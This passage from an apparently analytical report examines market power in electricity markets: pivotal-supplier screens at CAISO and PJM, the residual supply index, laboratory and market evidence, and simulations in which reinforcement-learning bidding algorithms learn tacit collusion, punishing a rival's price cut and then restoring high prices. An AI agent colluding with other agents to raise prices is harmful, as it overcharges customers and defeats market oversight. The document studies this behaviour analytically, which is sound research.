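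FERC uses these screens to decide whether a company may charge market prices at all. They are too coarse to show who has leverage on a particular transmission line at a given hour, so FERC also relies on the grid operators to limit market power as it arises.

### Testing each congested line

When a transmission line in California reaches its limit, the operator's software tests whether the suppliers that could relieve it face enough competition. More output on the importing side reduces the flow on the line, an effect engineers call counterflow. Power spreads over many paths, so an extra megawatt from a plant usually reduces the flow on any given line by less than a megawatt. The operator therefore multiplies each plant's capacity by a shift factor. With a shift factor of 0.4, for example, a 50 MW plant can provide 20 MW of counterflow.

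Bushnell and colleagues describe how the operator tests whether a line is competitive. It leaves out the counterflow of three companies and classes the line as non-competitive if the remaining suppliers could not keep the flow within the line's limit. The operator used to classify lines in advance through quarterly studies, but it now classifies them based on current conditions.

When a line is non-competitive, the software can cap the offers of suppliers that relieve it. The cap is the supplier's default energy bid, which is an estimate of its running cost, or the system-wide energy price if that is higher. In 2025, an average of 3,855 MW of day-ahead offers an hour were subject to this cap. The software lowered 28 per cent of them, which California ISO estimates brought only about 27 MW of extra output into use. Most suppliers on non-competitive lines had already offered competitive prices,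 perhaps partly because they knew the software would lower a high offer.

PJM also uses the three pivotal supplier test on congested lines, then checks whether the supplier's offer exceeds the competitive level and whether it would affect the market price. If the supplier fails all three checks, PJM is supposed to replace its offer with one based on cost. According to Monitoring Analytics, PJM does not always do this, and some suppliers that fail the three pivotal supplier test still run with a markup, or with inflexible operating terms that a cost-based offer would not have allowed. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), a presentation from April, repeats a high-priority recommendation from 2024, which PJM has not adopted, to run every supplier that fails the test on its cost-based offer.

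PJM's rules also apply only at the local level, so no rule limits what pivotal suppliers can gain when supply is tight across the whole region. The monitor still judged the energy market's results for 2025 competitive, because the owners of the stations that set the price generally offered power at close to their costs.

PJM's capacity market, in which suppliers commit to be available in a future year, has failed the three-supplier test in almost every auction since 2007, so the test cannot show which auctions deserve the most attention. PJM caps an offer in this market only if the seller fails the test, asks for more than its cap and would raise the clearing price by doing so.

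### Why three suppliers

California ISO justifies testing suppliers in groups by citing the risk that a few of them will restrain competition among themselves, since customers barely respond to price and new power stations take years to build. That risk is a reason to remove more than one supplier in the test, but neither it nor the arithmetic is a reason to choose three rather than two or four.

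FERC asked Bushnell and colleagues to examine the choice. They found no strong theoretical case for removing three suppliers rather than two, but defended three on practical grounds. California's test counted all remaining counterflow as competition, however expensive, and ignored start-up costs. Both shortcuts make a line look more competitive than it is, so removing an extra supplier helps offset them. The correction is rough because the size of the error depends on the remaining stations' costs, not on how many suppliers the operator removes.

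The choice of test has large effects. The researchers found that over about five months of 2012, suppliers offered 552 gigawatt-hours of counterflow at more than 1.2 times its default bid on lines that failed the three-supplier test. Under a two-supplier test, slightly more than half of this would have escaped mitigation on the line in question. This assumes that suppliers would have made the same offers under either test, though they might well have asked for more under the weaker one. The researchers could not rerun the market to see how prices would have changed, and they recommended keeping the existing test.

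### Mitigation by structure or by conduct

Other US grid operators use an approach called conduct and impact. They intervene when a supplier's offer is unusually high and materially affects prices in a region defined in advance. California's approach depends on whether conditions on a line would allow suppliers to exercise market power, regardless of whether they try. FERC has approved both approaches.

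Suppose the town's line carries 40 MW, plant A costs $50 per megawatt-hour to run, and a conduct rule allows offers and price effects of up to $100 above the competitive level. Plant A is pivotal, so it can offer power at $140 and set the price. The conduct rule allows this offer because it is only $90 above cost. A structural rule would lower the offer to about $50.

Now suppose gas prices jump and A's true cost rises to $70, while the operator's estimate stays at $50. The structural rule forces A to offer its power below cost, but the tolerance in the conduct rule protects it. Bushnell and colleagues call this error over-mitigation and the opposite error under-mitigation. Over-mitigation can also waste scarce supplies. If a station can run for only a limited number of hours a year and its default bid ignores the value of saving them, the operator may use up those hours early in the summer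 and have none left later, when they are worth more.

Both approaches have the problem of measuring costs, because they require an estimate of a competitive offer. A conduct rule does not require guessing how many suppliers might act together, because it applies to a high offer whether one supplier or five contributed to it. A structural screen works before anyone misbehaves, and a supplier cannot pass it just by keeping its offer slightly below a threshold. PJM combines elements of both in its procedure for congested lines, where it considers a supplier's offer and its effect on the price only if the supplier fails the structural test.

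### Why the index should predict market power

The California grid operator first used the residual supply index as a practical tool. Newbery later showed that, in a simple market, the markup can be derived directly from the index.

He considers a single market in which every supplier but one runs at full capacity. The others produce K in total, and the remaining supplier produces q, of which it has already sold x at a fixed price. Customers buy Q = K + q at the market price p. If the supplier produces one more unit, it earns p and pays its marginal cost, c. But the extra unit also lowers the market price by p/(εQ), and the supplier loses that amount on each of the q − x units it has not sold in advance. It stops expanding when the gain equals the loss:

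p − c = (p/ε) × (q − x)/Q

The residual supply index without this supplier is (K + x)/Q, because power it has already sold counts as supply that it cannot withhold. Since q = Q − K, the fraction (q − x)/Q equals 1 minus the index. Dividing both sides by p therefore gives

markup = (p − c)/p = (1 − residual supply index)/ε

If ε is 0.25 and the index is 0.9 at the resulting price, the markup is 40 per cent of the price, so a supplier with a marginal cost of $50 charges about $83. The same supplier charges $62.50 if the index is 0.95, and $50 if the index is 1. The supplier's total capacity and market share affect the markup only through the index.

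The link is looser when several equal suppliers have market power. Newbery shows that the same formula holds approximately if demand is close to total capacity. With more spare capacity it can go wrong. Suppose four suppliers choose quantities, have sold nothing in advance and face demand of 100 units at the resulting price. Each produces 25 whether it has capacity for 30 or for 40, so the model predicts the same markup in both cases, although the index is 0.9 in one and 1.2 in the other. Much of the index's predictive value in this model comes from the contracts it takes into account. (In the German data that Newbery discusses, markups did fall as the index rose, but the index explained only about 2 per cent of their variation.)

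Newbery's formula also fails when demand is completely fixed, because ε is then zero. Lin and Bitar cover that case, for a network with limited lines. They compare the cost of generating power when suppliers bid strategically with the lowest possible cost. If no supplier is pivotal, they prove that

strategic cost / lowest cost ≤ 1 + max [market share / (residual supply index − 1)]

where the maximum is over all suppliers. They define both measures relative to the largest amount of power that a supplier's location could be called on to produce, including exports. Market share here means the supplier's capacity divided by that amount, up to a limit of 1, and the index counts only other suppliers at the same location.

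Suppose five equal suppliers at one location serve a demand of 100 MW. If each has 50 MW, its market share by this definition is 0.5 and its index is 200/100, or 2. The bound is 1 + 0.5/1, so strategic bidding can raise the cost of generation by at most 50 per cent. If each has 26 MW, its market share falls to 0.26 and its index to 1.04. The bound rises to 1 + 0.26/0.04, or 7.5 times the lowest cost. Each supplier owns a fifth of the capacity in both cases, so an HHI based on capacity stays at 2,000.

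The same factor limits prices. When a supplier is not running at full capacity, the price can be at most 1.5 times that supplier's marginal cost in the market with ample capacity, and at most 7.5 times in the tight one. If all five suppliers had the same constant cost per megawatt-hour, strategic bidding would waste nothing, because the power would cost the same to produce whichever of them supplied it, but customers could still pay too much.

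The proof assumes that demand is fixed, that each supplier's costs rise at least in proportion to its output, and that starting a station costs nothing. It also assumes that each supplier owns capacity at only one location and must offer all of it, but can ask for very high prices for the last few units. Finally, it assumes that the suppliers and the grid operator choose at the same time, so suppliers do not fully anticipate how their offers will change the flows on the lines. When lines have plenty of room, this last assumption makes competition look weaker than it would be if the operator chose last, as real operators do.

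The most important assumption is that no supplier is pivotal. Lin and Bitar give an example in which the waste has no upper limit when that assumption fails. The theorem does not cover the town with plants A, B and C, even after the upgrade to 60 MW, because the theorem's index ignores imports and A's local rivals have only 50 MW between them. The bound also assumes a single round of bidding in which each supplier acts for itself, so a high index limits what one supplier can do alone but does not rule out a cartel among patient suppliers.

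## How human suppliers behave when they are pivotal: laboratory and market evidence

In theory, a pivotal supplier can charge a high price alone, and jointly pivotal suppliers have a reason to coordinate. Experiments with paid subjects and electricity market records show how far people act on these opportunities. In a laboratory, the researcher sets each seller's costs and can make a seller pivotal by changing its capacity, so it is fairly easy to see how far prices rise and why. Market records cover experienced traders and large sums, but outsiders have to estimate the sellers' costs and guess at their motives.

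### Sellers in laboratory markets

In *Pivotal Suppliers and Market Power in Experimental Supply Function Competition* (2014), Brandts, Reynolds and Schram had subjects compete roughly as power companies do. Each seller submitted a supply function, a schedule of how much it would sell at each price. The researchers varied demand, total capacity and how evenly the sellers shared that capacity to isolate the effect of these conditions on market power. According to the 2011 working paper on the same experiment, pivotal sellers exercised their market power.

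This result does not require coordination. If a seller's rivals all submit steep schedules, meaning that they add little output as the price rises, the seller loses few sales by asking for more, so its best reply is a steep schedule. If the rivals submit flat schedules, asking for more would lose it most of its sales, so it keeps its own schedule flat too. Low and high prices can therefore both be stable in a single round, without threats or promises. The subjects' behaviour fell within the range of outcomes that this model allows, but did not fit three narrower theories that each predict a single outcome. Many outcomes would fit a range that wide, so the fit is weak support for the model, but it does show that the prices can be explained without collusion. The wide range also means that theory was better at predicting whether pivotal sellers would use their power than how much they would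 charge.

Ownership alone can create this kind of power. In another experimental design, two large firms each own some cheap stations and some of intermediate cost, and either firm can profit by withholding output without a partner. Suppose one of them has 60 MW that costs $20 per megawatt-hour to run and 20 MW that costs $40. At a price of $45, it earns $1,600 an hour by running everything. If leaving the 20 MW idle raises the price to $70, it earns $3,000 an hour from the other 60 MW. In the comparison market, the experimenters transfer some of the intermediate stations to two other firms, and no firm can then gain by withholding on its own. The stations are the same in both markets, so any difference in price comes from who controls them. The experiment reproduced price spikes like those in real power markets.

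Zimmerman, Bernard and colleagues compared three auction formats with two, four and six competitors. The number of competitors affected the results more than the format did, and subjects exploited market power heavily when there were only two. The comparison does not show whether high prices in two-seller markets came from either seller acting alone or from both holding back from competing.

Adding sellers does less to reduce market power when transmission lines are the bottleneck. *Market Power and Power Markets* describes experiments over the internet with people from the electricity industry. On a realistic grid, some participants kept their profits near the monopoly level because of where their power stations were, and having more sellers did not necessarily reduce market power. This is another example of a load pocket, where a seller can exercise market power without an agreement with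 other sellers.

### Traders on a network

Choi, Galeotti and Goyal (2017), in *Trading in Networks*, tested the model of fee-setting intermediaries described earlier, using networks of up to ten subjects. Intermediaries took most of the gains from trade when every route passed through the same trader, and only then. Nearly every possible trade took place.

The model allows high fees even when no trader is critical, but the subjects usually avoided that outcome, so competition between routes limited fees more reliably than the model guarantees. Traders on the same route can also lose a sale if their combined fees are too high, and the subjects mostly avoided that too. They therefore coordinated well enough to keep trade going, but the high fees came from traders in critical positions, not from groups of dispensable traders holding out together.

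The pattern weakened in larger networks. *Effect of Network Topology and Node Centrality on Trading* (Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2020) compares random networks with small-world networks, where most links are local and a few are long shortcuts. Prices were higher and trade was significantly less efficient in the small-world networks, but a trader's location did not much affect its price. Traders on the cheapest routes tended to raise their fees, and the others tended to lower theirs.

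A trader who follows that rule of thumb reacts to recent sales and does not need to know the map. The trader may therefore charge too little in a critical position or too much in an ordinary one. In a large system, a structural screen could identify leverage that its holder has not yet noticed.

### California and Britain

The best-known market failure in this field is the California electricity crisis of 2000–2001. According to Lin and Bitar, some producers strategically withheld capacity, which cost consumers and businesses more than $40 billion and led to the bankruptcy of the large utility Pacific Gas and Electric. As the last section noted, no supplier had more than 20 per cent of the market.

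The residual supply index was a better indicator of market power than market share. Lin and Bitar report that California's grid operator found a significant negative correlation between the hourly index and markup. Sheffrin found, as a rule of thumb, that prices were close to competitive on average when the index, calculated without the largest supplier, was at least 1.2.

A supplier stops being pivotal once the index reaches 1, so a threshold of 1.2 is higher than expected. When the index was between 1 and 1.2, the remaining capacity may have been sufficient but expensive, or several suppliers may have been holding back capacity at once. Hourly data on the index and price are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

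The same threshold is also mild evidence against widespread coordination. If the two largest suppliers each own 20 per cent of all capacity and the index without one of them is 1.2, total capacity must be 1.5 times demand. The index without both is then 0.9, so the pair is jointly pivotal. If the largest suppliers own only 10 per cent each, any three of them are jointly pivotal at the same threshold. Groups that could have forced up the price together may therefore have been common in hours when prices were close to competitive. Coordination cannot have been the normal result of joint pivotality in those hours, although average prices can hide exceptions.

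Lin and Bitar tested their own price limit on British data from the winter of 1999–2000. Their formula caps the price at a multiple of a producer's marginal cost, and the multiple grows as the index falls towards 1. They lacked figures for the producer's cost and market share. They inferred from the observed prices that its marginal cost was at most £8 per megawatt-hour, and they set the market share at its highest possible value, 1. The limit then becomes

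price ≤ £8 × index / (index − 1)

which is £16 at an index of 2, £48 at 1.2 and £88 at 1.1. Apart from a few outliers, the highest prices at each level of the index lay close to this curve.

The striking fit is only a limited test of the formula, because the £8 came from the same prices that the formula was meant to explain. With a market share of 0.3 instead of 1, the limit at an index of 1.1 would be £32, far below the highest prices. Costs also rise when demand is high, because the operator has to run more expensive stations, and holding the £8 fixed attributes all of that increase to market power. The British data support the curve's general shape, with high prices becoming possible as the index approaches 1. They give little support for using the curve to predict the typical price, since many prices fell well below it.

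### Markups in four European markets

Swinand, Scully and colleagues, in *Modelling EU Electricity Market Competition Using the Residual Supply Index*, used much better data, which the European Commission had collected on hourly output, plant characteristics and contracts for 2003–2005. They simulated the cheapest way to run the power stations in each hour and used the resulting system marginal cost as a benchmark for prices on the power exchanges. They then measured how the markup over cost changed with each large supplier's Residual Supply Index.

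The table gives the results. Its last column shows the effect of the largest supplier's index when the second-largest supplier's index is 1. These estimates come from the fuller regression, which controls for spare capacity, fuel prices, season and time of day.

| Market | Rise in markup when the index falls by 0.1 (percentage points of cost) | Variation in markups that the index alone explains | Rise in markup after the other factors |
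|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 12–14 | 35–36% | 4 |
| Great Britain | 9 | about 20% | 17 |
| Germany | 19–24 | 11–15% | 4, not statistically significant |
| Netherlands | 12 | 11% | about 0 |

When the index was the only explanatory variable, its estimated effect was in the predicted direction for every supplier, and the estimates were precise. But most of the variation in markups had other causes, even in Spain. Scarce capacity can also raise prices above the cost of the last station running, even when nobody is withholding anything, so the researchers added spare capacity to the regression. The effect then almost vanished in the Netherlands at that level of the second supplier's index. In Germany, markups were higher when the second-largest supplier was easier to replace, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

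The index may still be useful despite these weaker results. Spare capacity and the index both depend on total capacity divided by demand, so they rise and fall together almost by construction, and a regression has difficulty separating their effects. Still, a regulator who saw a low index and a high price in the same hour could not assume that one supplier's leverage explained the whole markup.

Swinand and colleagues also tested the simple formula that the markup equals (1 − index)/ε. If the formula holds, the fitted line should have a slope and a constant of equal size. The two were statistically indistinguishable in size in Spain and the Netherlands, but not in Britain. The Dutch result deserves little weight because its slopes of 37 and 46 imply that a fall of 0.1 in the index would raise the Lerner index by about 4, and the Lerner index cannot exceed 1 unless marginal cost is negative.

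### Bids on California's congested lines

A price depends on everyone's behaviour, so individual bids are a closer test. The 2013 study by Bushnell and colleagues, the surveillance committee that defended the three pivotal supplier test, compared day-ahead bids from 2012 with each station's default energy bid, which the operator sets at 110 per cent of estimated running cost. The fewer suppliers the operator has to remove before a line fails the test, the more leverage those suppliers have. If leverage drives bidding, suppliers should bid higher on lines that fail even a two-supplier test than on lines that fail only when three or four are removed.

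The committee focused on six lines where it mattered most whether the operator removed two suppliers or three. It compared bids from each line's three largest suppliers with bids from smaller ones, counting a bid as high if it exceeded 1.2 times the default. The largest suppliers bid high much more often than the small ones, but the number of suppliers removed in the test made little difference. The largest suppliers were only about 5 per cent more likely to bid high on lines that failed even the two-supplier test than on all lines that failed the three-supplier test, and the difference was smaller still when the committee weighted bids by the relief they could provide to the line.

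The results are similar across all congested lines. In August 2012, merchant companies, which sell power for profit and have no retail customers to supply, submitted 12,357 bids for stations that could relieve lines failing the three-supplier test. Slightly under half of these bids were high. Of the 12,357 bids, 8,334 concerned lines that would also have failed a two-supplier test, and roughly half of those were high.

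Station ownership mattered far more. During congested hours, about a third of merchant bids were high, compared with less than 5 per cent of bids from stations under utility control. A utility that buys more power than it sells loses money when the price rises, so it has little reason to use a pivotal position to raise prices. Even merchants outside the three largest suppliers bid high around 40 per cent of the time on the six lines. About 7 per cent of merchant bids were more than five times the default.

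The committee also looked at low bids. Mitigation reduces an offer only to the default bid, which already includes a 10 per cent margin. A supplier with market power could therefore safely bid the full default, while one facing competition would have to bid closer to its cost, so low bids should become rarer as competition weakens. The committee found no such pattern, and low bids were slightly more common on the lines that failed the two-supplier test.

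The committee's clearest evidence of strategic bidding came from comparing merchant stations by how often they could relieve congestion on one of the twelve lines that were most often uncompetitive. An increase of 10 percentage points in that frequency went with bids about $32 per megawatt-hour further above the default. The most affected stations could relieve such congestion about 12 per cent of the time, so their bids were an estimated $40 or slightly less further above the default than those of stations that never could. Bids above the default were also more common during congestion. Random errors in the cost estimates would not produce these patterns, but the committee warned that other factors could.

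Mitigation complicates all of these comparisons. A supplier that expects the operator to lower its bid has less reason to raise it, so bids on lines that fail the three-supplier test may be lower than they would be without the rule. This could explain why the committee found so little difference between failing the two-supplier test and failing only the three-supplier test. Mitigation might also push bids up, because a supplier that is sure of being mitigated loses little by bidding very high. Merchants also bid high somewhat more often on lines that passed the three-supplier test but would have failed a four-supplier one. Those lines did not trigger mitigation, so the expectation of it could not have held bids down.

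The relationship could also be weak for two other reasons. The same three large companies appeared in each comparison, and they may have bid the same way throughout because they could not predict when a line would fill. The tests also ignored rivals' costs, so a supplier that passed the strictest version could still have more power than one that failed an easier version.

The study measured high bids but not whether suppliers responded to one another. The committee thought the three-supplier test might catch coordinated conduct better than the two-supplier test, but knew of no empirical analysis that supported this.

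An experiment can separate the effects of leverage and mitigation more cleanly. Knowledge Problem's *An Experimental Test of Automated Market Power Mitigation Finds the Procedures Work* describes an experiment that tested a conduct-and-impact rule, which compares each offer with its recent average. The rule kept prices close to marginal cost when power station owners had little market power in uncongested periods, but owners with a lot of market power in those periods gradually raised the price well above cost.

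A benchmark based on past offers lets owners raise their prices in steps. If the rule tolerates offers up to $20 above the average, an owner with a cost of $50 can ask for $70 until the average approaches $70, and then ask for $90. One owner with enough market power could do this alone, or several could by following each other, so the price path does not show whether owners coordinated.

### When a failed screen has no visible effect

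Screens differ in how many hours they flag, even for the same market. California's market monitor found that about 325 hours of 2017 were structurally uncompetitive across the system, and expected about 500 in 2018 because more than 3,750 MW of gas capacity was due to change hands. The grid operator's study, CAISO (2019), found 55 such hours in 2018 when it removed the three largest suppliers, and 20 when it removed the two largest.

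Most of the gap arose because the operator and the monitor counted different things. The operator included virtual bids, which are offers in the day-ahead market with no power station behind them, and the monitor did not. The monitor also used figures that the market software had already adjusted for its own solution, so a station left off in that solution could count as having no supply even though its owner had offered it. Including virtual bids may be reasonable for the day-ahead price, since virtual sellers compete in that market, but those bids cannot supply power in real time.

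Neither count measures how suppliers behaved. California's suppliers exercised little or no market power in most of the uncompetitive hours of 2018. PJM's monitor judged the 2025 results competitive, although the day-ahead market failed the monitor's test on almost every day.

When a market fails a test this often, the test cannot identify the few days on which suppliers will raise prices. Failure is more informative in California, where it is rarer (23 day-ahead hours in 2025), but the hours that fail also have high demand and high costs. A fair comparison would need hours with similar costs but different degrees of pivotality, and suppliers who did not expect anyone to lower their bids.

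### Telling coordination from unilateral pricing in Alberta

Alberta, Canada, is a useful case because economists there have directly studied whether high offers reflect coordination. Brown and Eckert posed this question in the title of a 2022 article on pricing patterns, "Unilateral Market Power or Coordinated Behavior?" In *Analyzing Firm Behaviour in Restructured Electricity Markets*, they address the empirical difficulties of residual demand analysis, a standard method for answering it.

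A firm's residual demand is the amount it can sell at each price after its rivals have sold what they offered at that price. The analyst takes the rivals' offers as given and calculates which offer would have earned the firm the most. The firm's own interest is enough to explain that offer, but if the firm asked for a higher price and gave up profit, it may have been keeping the price high for the group.

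Suppose customers need 100 MW. A firm's rivals offer 60 MW at $20 per MW, 30 MW at $60 and 10 MW at $150. The firm has 50 MW, which costs $20 per MW to run. If it asks for just under $60, it sells 40 MW and makes a profit of about $1,600. If it asks for just under $150, it sells only 10 MW and makes about $1,300. An analyst who saw it ask for the higher price would conclude that it had sacrificed $300, which looks like restraint on behalf of a cartel.

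But the firm had to bid before it knew its rivals' offers. If it expected 5 MW of the $60 power to be out of service, it would have counted on selling 15 MW at $150 and earning about $1,950. The higher offer would then have been its best choice even without coordination. A small forecasting error is therefore enough to reverse the analyst's conclusion, and the analyst cannot observe the forecast.

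Contracts matter as much. If the firm had already sold 30 MW at a fixed price and produced less than that, it would have to buy the difference, so a higher market price would hurt it. The $150 offer would then be much harder to explain as self-interest, but an analyst who did not know about the contract would miss this. Start-up costs can also change the result, since a station may have to recover them within a few hours.

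The method can also miss coordination. When two suppliers take turns bidding high, as in Fabra's model, each bid is the best reply to the other, so an analyst who examined one hour at a time would find nothing wrong. The alternation across hours would be the evidence of coordination, but changes in cost or maintenance could also cause it.

High offers in Alberta are also hard to interpret because its market is energy-only. Companies receive no separate payments for capacity, so they must recover the cost of building power stations from energy prices, and nobody would invest unless those prices exceeded running costs in some hours. A high offer may therefore be part of how the market is supposed to work, an exercise of one firm's market power, or a contribution to a cartel, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

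### Why laboratory and market results differ

In both the experiments and the market records, people who profit from high prices tend to charge more when buyers cannot easily replace them. Both also show that location on a network can give a seller this power even in a market with many sellers. Pivotal subjects in the laboratory used this power consistently, but many pivotal suppliers in California and PJM offered their electricity at close to cost.

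Incentives probably explain much of the difference. An experimental seller normally keeps the extra profit when it raises its price. A power company may gain less from a higher price if it has sold its output in advance, must buy power for its own customers, or expects the operator to cap its offer. In California, merchants and utilities bid very differently on the same congested lines, which fits this explanation. Knowledge may explain some of the rest. A company cannot plan around a line that fills without warning, just as traders in the large experimental networks did not price according to their position.

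The evidence on coordination is much thinner. Most of the laboratory prices can be explained by suppliers acting independently, and market data rarely allow researchers to rule that explanation out. The human evidence therefore gives good reason to expect that a self-interested agent will exploit a pivotal position, but only weak grounds for predicting that jointly pivotal agents will coordinate. It is also a reason to check what an agent gains before assuming that it will use its leverage. The insurer's payment agents resemble a utility if they gain nothing from delay, and a merchant if their reward depends on the fee they can extract for each claim.

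## Simulations of learning algorithms on constrained grids

In a simulated electricity market, a researcher can remove a transmission limit and rerun the market with everything else unchanged, or force one bidder to deviate and record exactly how the others respond. Nobody can do either in a real market. Simulated bidders also have no contracts or sister companies that an outsider might overlook, so their bids are easier to explain. However, they learn by trial and error, and high prices can result from poor learning as well as from coordination.

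### Pricing algorithms with unlimited capacity

The experiment behind much of the current debate had no bottleneck. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two algorithms set prices for competing products, and either could serve every customer who wanted to buy. The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. After each round, it updated one entry:

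new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the learning rate, and δ is the discount factor from the patience condition. The algorithm usually charged the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes explored by picking a price at random. It explored constantly at first and then less and less.

Two algorithms gained on average 85 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. Three gained 64 per cent and four gained 56 per cent. When the researchers forced one of two algorithms to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the algorithm forced to cut its price earned less profit than if it had kept the price high.

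The high prices also depended on memory and patience, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts. When the algorithms gave future profits less weight (a δ of 0.35), the gain fell to 16 per cent, and the restriction to 15 prices could account for most of that. Algorithms with no memory of past prices also gained little. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports similar punishments in a market simple enough that the strategies can be interpreted. The most successful algorithms learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating a choice after a good result and changing it after a bad one.

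### Learning bidders in electricity markets

*Agent-Based Analysis of Capacity Withholding and Tacit Collusion in Electricity Markets* (2007) simulated generators that used reinforcement learning in a repeated hourly auction with local prices. Learning bidders can also raise prices without coordinating. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, 2020) found that prices rose steeply once a company that bid strategically controlled more than about 35 per cent of capacity.

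In *The emerging threat of artificial intelligence on competition in liberalized electricity markets*, Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan (2022) looked specifically for collusion. They used deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates with a neural network. They counted an outcome as collusive if every bidder earned more than it would in any Nash equilibrium of a single round. In a Nash equilibrium, no bidder can gain by changing only its own bid.

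This definition has two drawbacks. The researcher has to find every equilibrium, which is practical only in a small, simple market. High profits also do not show whether the bidders hold back because they expect retaliation or because they have not noticed that they could earn more.

### One small market in eighteen versions

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) adapted the same test grid, which has seven buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Earlier researchers had designed it as a small market in which strong collusion was possible, so it is well suited to looking for collusion but a poor guide to how common it is.

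The grid has four generators, named after their buses. G1 can produce 42 MW, G2 can produce 35 MW, and G5 and G6 can produce 40 MW each. G1 and G2 always cost €20 per megawatt-hour to run. G5 and G6 also cost €20 when the cost spread is low. When the spread is medium, G5 costs €30 and G6 costs €10, and when it is high, G5 costs €40 and G6 costs €1. Total demand is 66, 85 or 96 MW. The researchers ran every combination of cost spread and demand with and without line limits, which gives 18 environments.

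Each bidder chooses only the slope of its offers. A bidder with a cost of €20 and a slope of 100, for example, offers the first twelfth of its capacity at about €24 and the last twelfth at about €116. A bidder with a slope of zero offers everything at cost, and the maximum slope is 4,000.

The bidders learned with an algorithm called TD3, in which one neural network chooses the slope and others, called critics, estimate how profitable that choice will be. The bidders chose slopes at random for the first 4,000 of the 100,000 rounds, then added random changes to their choices that gradually shrank. The results come from the last 10,000 rounds. During training, the critics could use information about the whole market. Competing companies would not normally train their software this way, so these bidders may have coordinated more easily than independent ones would.

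Markups were modest without line limits and much higher with them. When the limits applied, markups also rose with demand and were higher when the generators had similar costs, but neither pattern was clear without the limits. Each pair of environments differed only in the network, so the results are good evidence that line limits increase market power among learning bidders, at least on this grid.

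The environments without line limits are also informative, because the generators' capacities show how indispensable they were:

| Total demand | Residual supply index without the largest generator | Without the largest two | Without the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 MW | 1.74 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| 85 MW | 1.35 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 96 MW | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.36 |

No generator was pivotal by itself. Any two were jointly pivotal when demand was 85 or 96 MW, but at 66 MW it took three. If joint pivotality were enough to make these bidders coordinate, markups should have been clearly higher at 85 and 96 MW than at 66 MW, but they were not. The bidders may have coordinated a little, but they did not learn to exploit the opportunity fully.

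### Three tests for collusion

To find out where the high markups came from, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou first looked for environments in which collusion seemed most likely. They wanted bids stable enough to disturb in a test, bidders that were not all at the maximum slope, and at least one bidder that could earn more in the short run by deviating. This left three environments, all with line limits, and the researchers applied three tests to each:

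- **Forced deviation.** As described earlier, the researchers make one generator maximise its immediate profit, given its rivals' latest offers, and check whether the rivals punish it and later relent.
- **Short-sighted bidders.** The researchers train the bidders again with a very low discount factor and very little memory. Bidders that collude because they fear future punishment should now compete harder.
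- **Successive best responses.** Starting from the learned offers, each generator in turn switches to whatever offer earns it the most immediately. If the bidders had been colluding, the first to switch should gain at first and later earn less than before.

| Demand and cost spread | Generator forced to deviate | Rivals' response | Response from short-sighted rivals | Profits under successive best responses |
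|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, high spread | G1 | All cut their offers, then raised them again | Almost none | Rose at first, then generally fell below the starting level |
| Low demand, medium spread | G1 | G5 and G6 cut their offers, G2 barely reacted | Almost none | Rose at first, then fell below the starting level for all four |
| Medium demand, high spread | G5 | No clear punishment | Almost none | No such pattern |

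The researchers concluded that both low-demand cases were consistent with tacit collusion and that the medium-demand case reflected structural market power.

The forced deviation provides most of the evidence for this conclusion, and the other two tests add less than the table suggests. Short-sighted bidders did not consistently lower their offers, although the researchers had expected them to. In the test that removed the bidders' memory, the low-demand cases passed only because the bidders no longer punished a forced deviation. But a bidder that cannot remember the last round cannot react to it, so the punishment had to disappear whether or not it had kept prices high.

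The test of successive best responses partly repeats how the researchers chose the cases, since they had already required that a deviation be profitable in the short run. The later fall in profits is new information, because it shows that the bidders were better off with the learned offers than with a price war. It does not show that they avoided deviating for that reason, since a bidder that had never discovered the profitable deviation would also pass the test.

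### Why G2 joined one punishment and not the other

G2 had the same cost and capacity in both low-demand cases, but it helped punish G1 only when the cost spread was high. The researchers attribute this difference to which other generators could take sales from G1.

With the high cost spread, G6 costs only €1 to run, but the lines limit how much power it can deliver. G5 can produce more, but at €40, so a punishment would be weak without G2's 35 MW at €20. With the medium spread, G5's cost falls to €30 and G6 has more deliverable spare capacity. G5 and G6 can then punish G1 without G2, so G2 can avoid the cost of cutting its own offers and still benefit when prices recover.

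G2 was needed for the punishment in one case but not in the other. If this is right, a bottleneck affects who has to help enforce collusion as well as who can raise the price. This explanation also fits the theory of capacity limits, in which how harsh a punishment is depends on how much the punishers can supply.

The researchers call this explanation plausible but did not test it directly. They could have reduced G5's capacity in the medium-spread case to see whether G2 began to take part. They also do not report training the bidders more than once in each environment, so G2's inaction could be due to chance in a single run. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and found that final prices and the severity of punishment varied considerably from session to session, although the algorithms and the market were identical.

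### Did line limits cause the collusion?

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the danger of tacit collusion is realistic, "particularly under binding network constraints". Their results are better evidence that the danger is realistic than that binding constraints increase it. They did not apply the three tests to any environment without line limits, so bidders in those environments might also have punished deviations. Collusion can arise without any bottleneck, as the experiments with unlimited capacity show, and modest markups do not rule it out.

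The tests also left out most environments with line limits. Markups were highest when demand was high and the generators had similar costs, but none of the tested cases had either feature. The study therefore shows that line limits raised prices, but it does not show whether they made coordination more likely.

Two of the tested cases had the same line limits and the same high cost spread, but demand was 66 MW in one and 85 MW in the other. The bidders appeared to collude at 66 MW, while at 85 MW the researchers found only structural market power. This is consistent with coordination being most common at moderate scarcity and becoming unnecessary as supply tightens. But this is only one pair of cases, and the researchers forced G1 to deviate in one and G5 in the other. G5 was the most expensive generator, so its rivals may have responded differently for reasons unrelated to demand.

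The short-sighted bidders support the structural explanation more directly. If bidders with almost no memory or concern for the future still ask for high prices, the threat of punishment cannot be the main reason. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that the line limits gave generators enough market power to profit from high offers immediately. Part of the markup in the two apparently collusive cases would then have existed without collusion.

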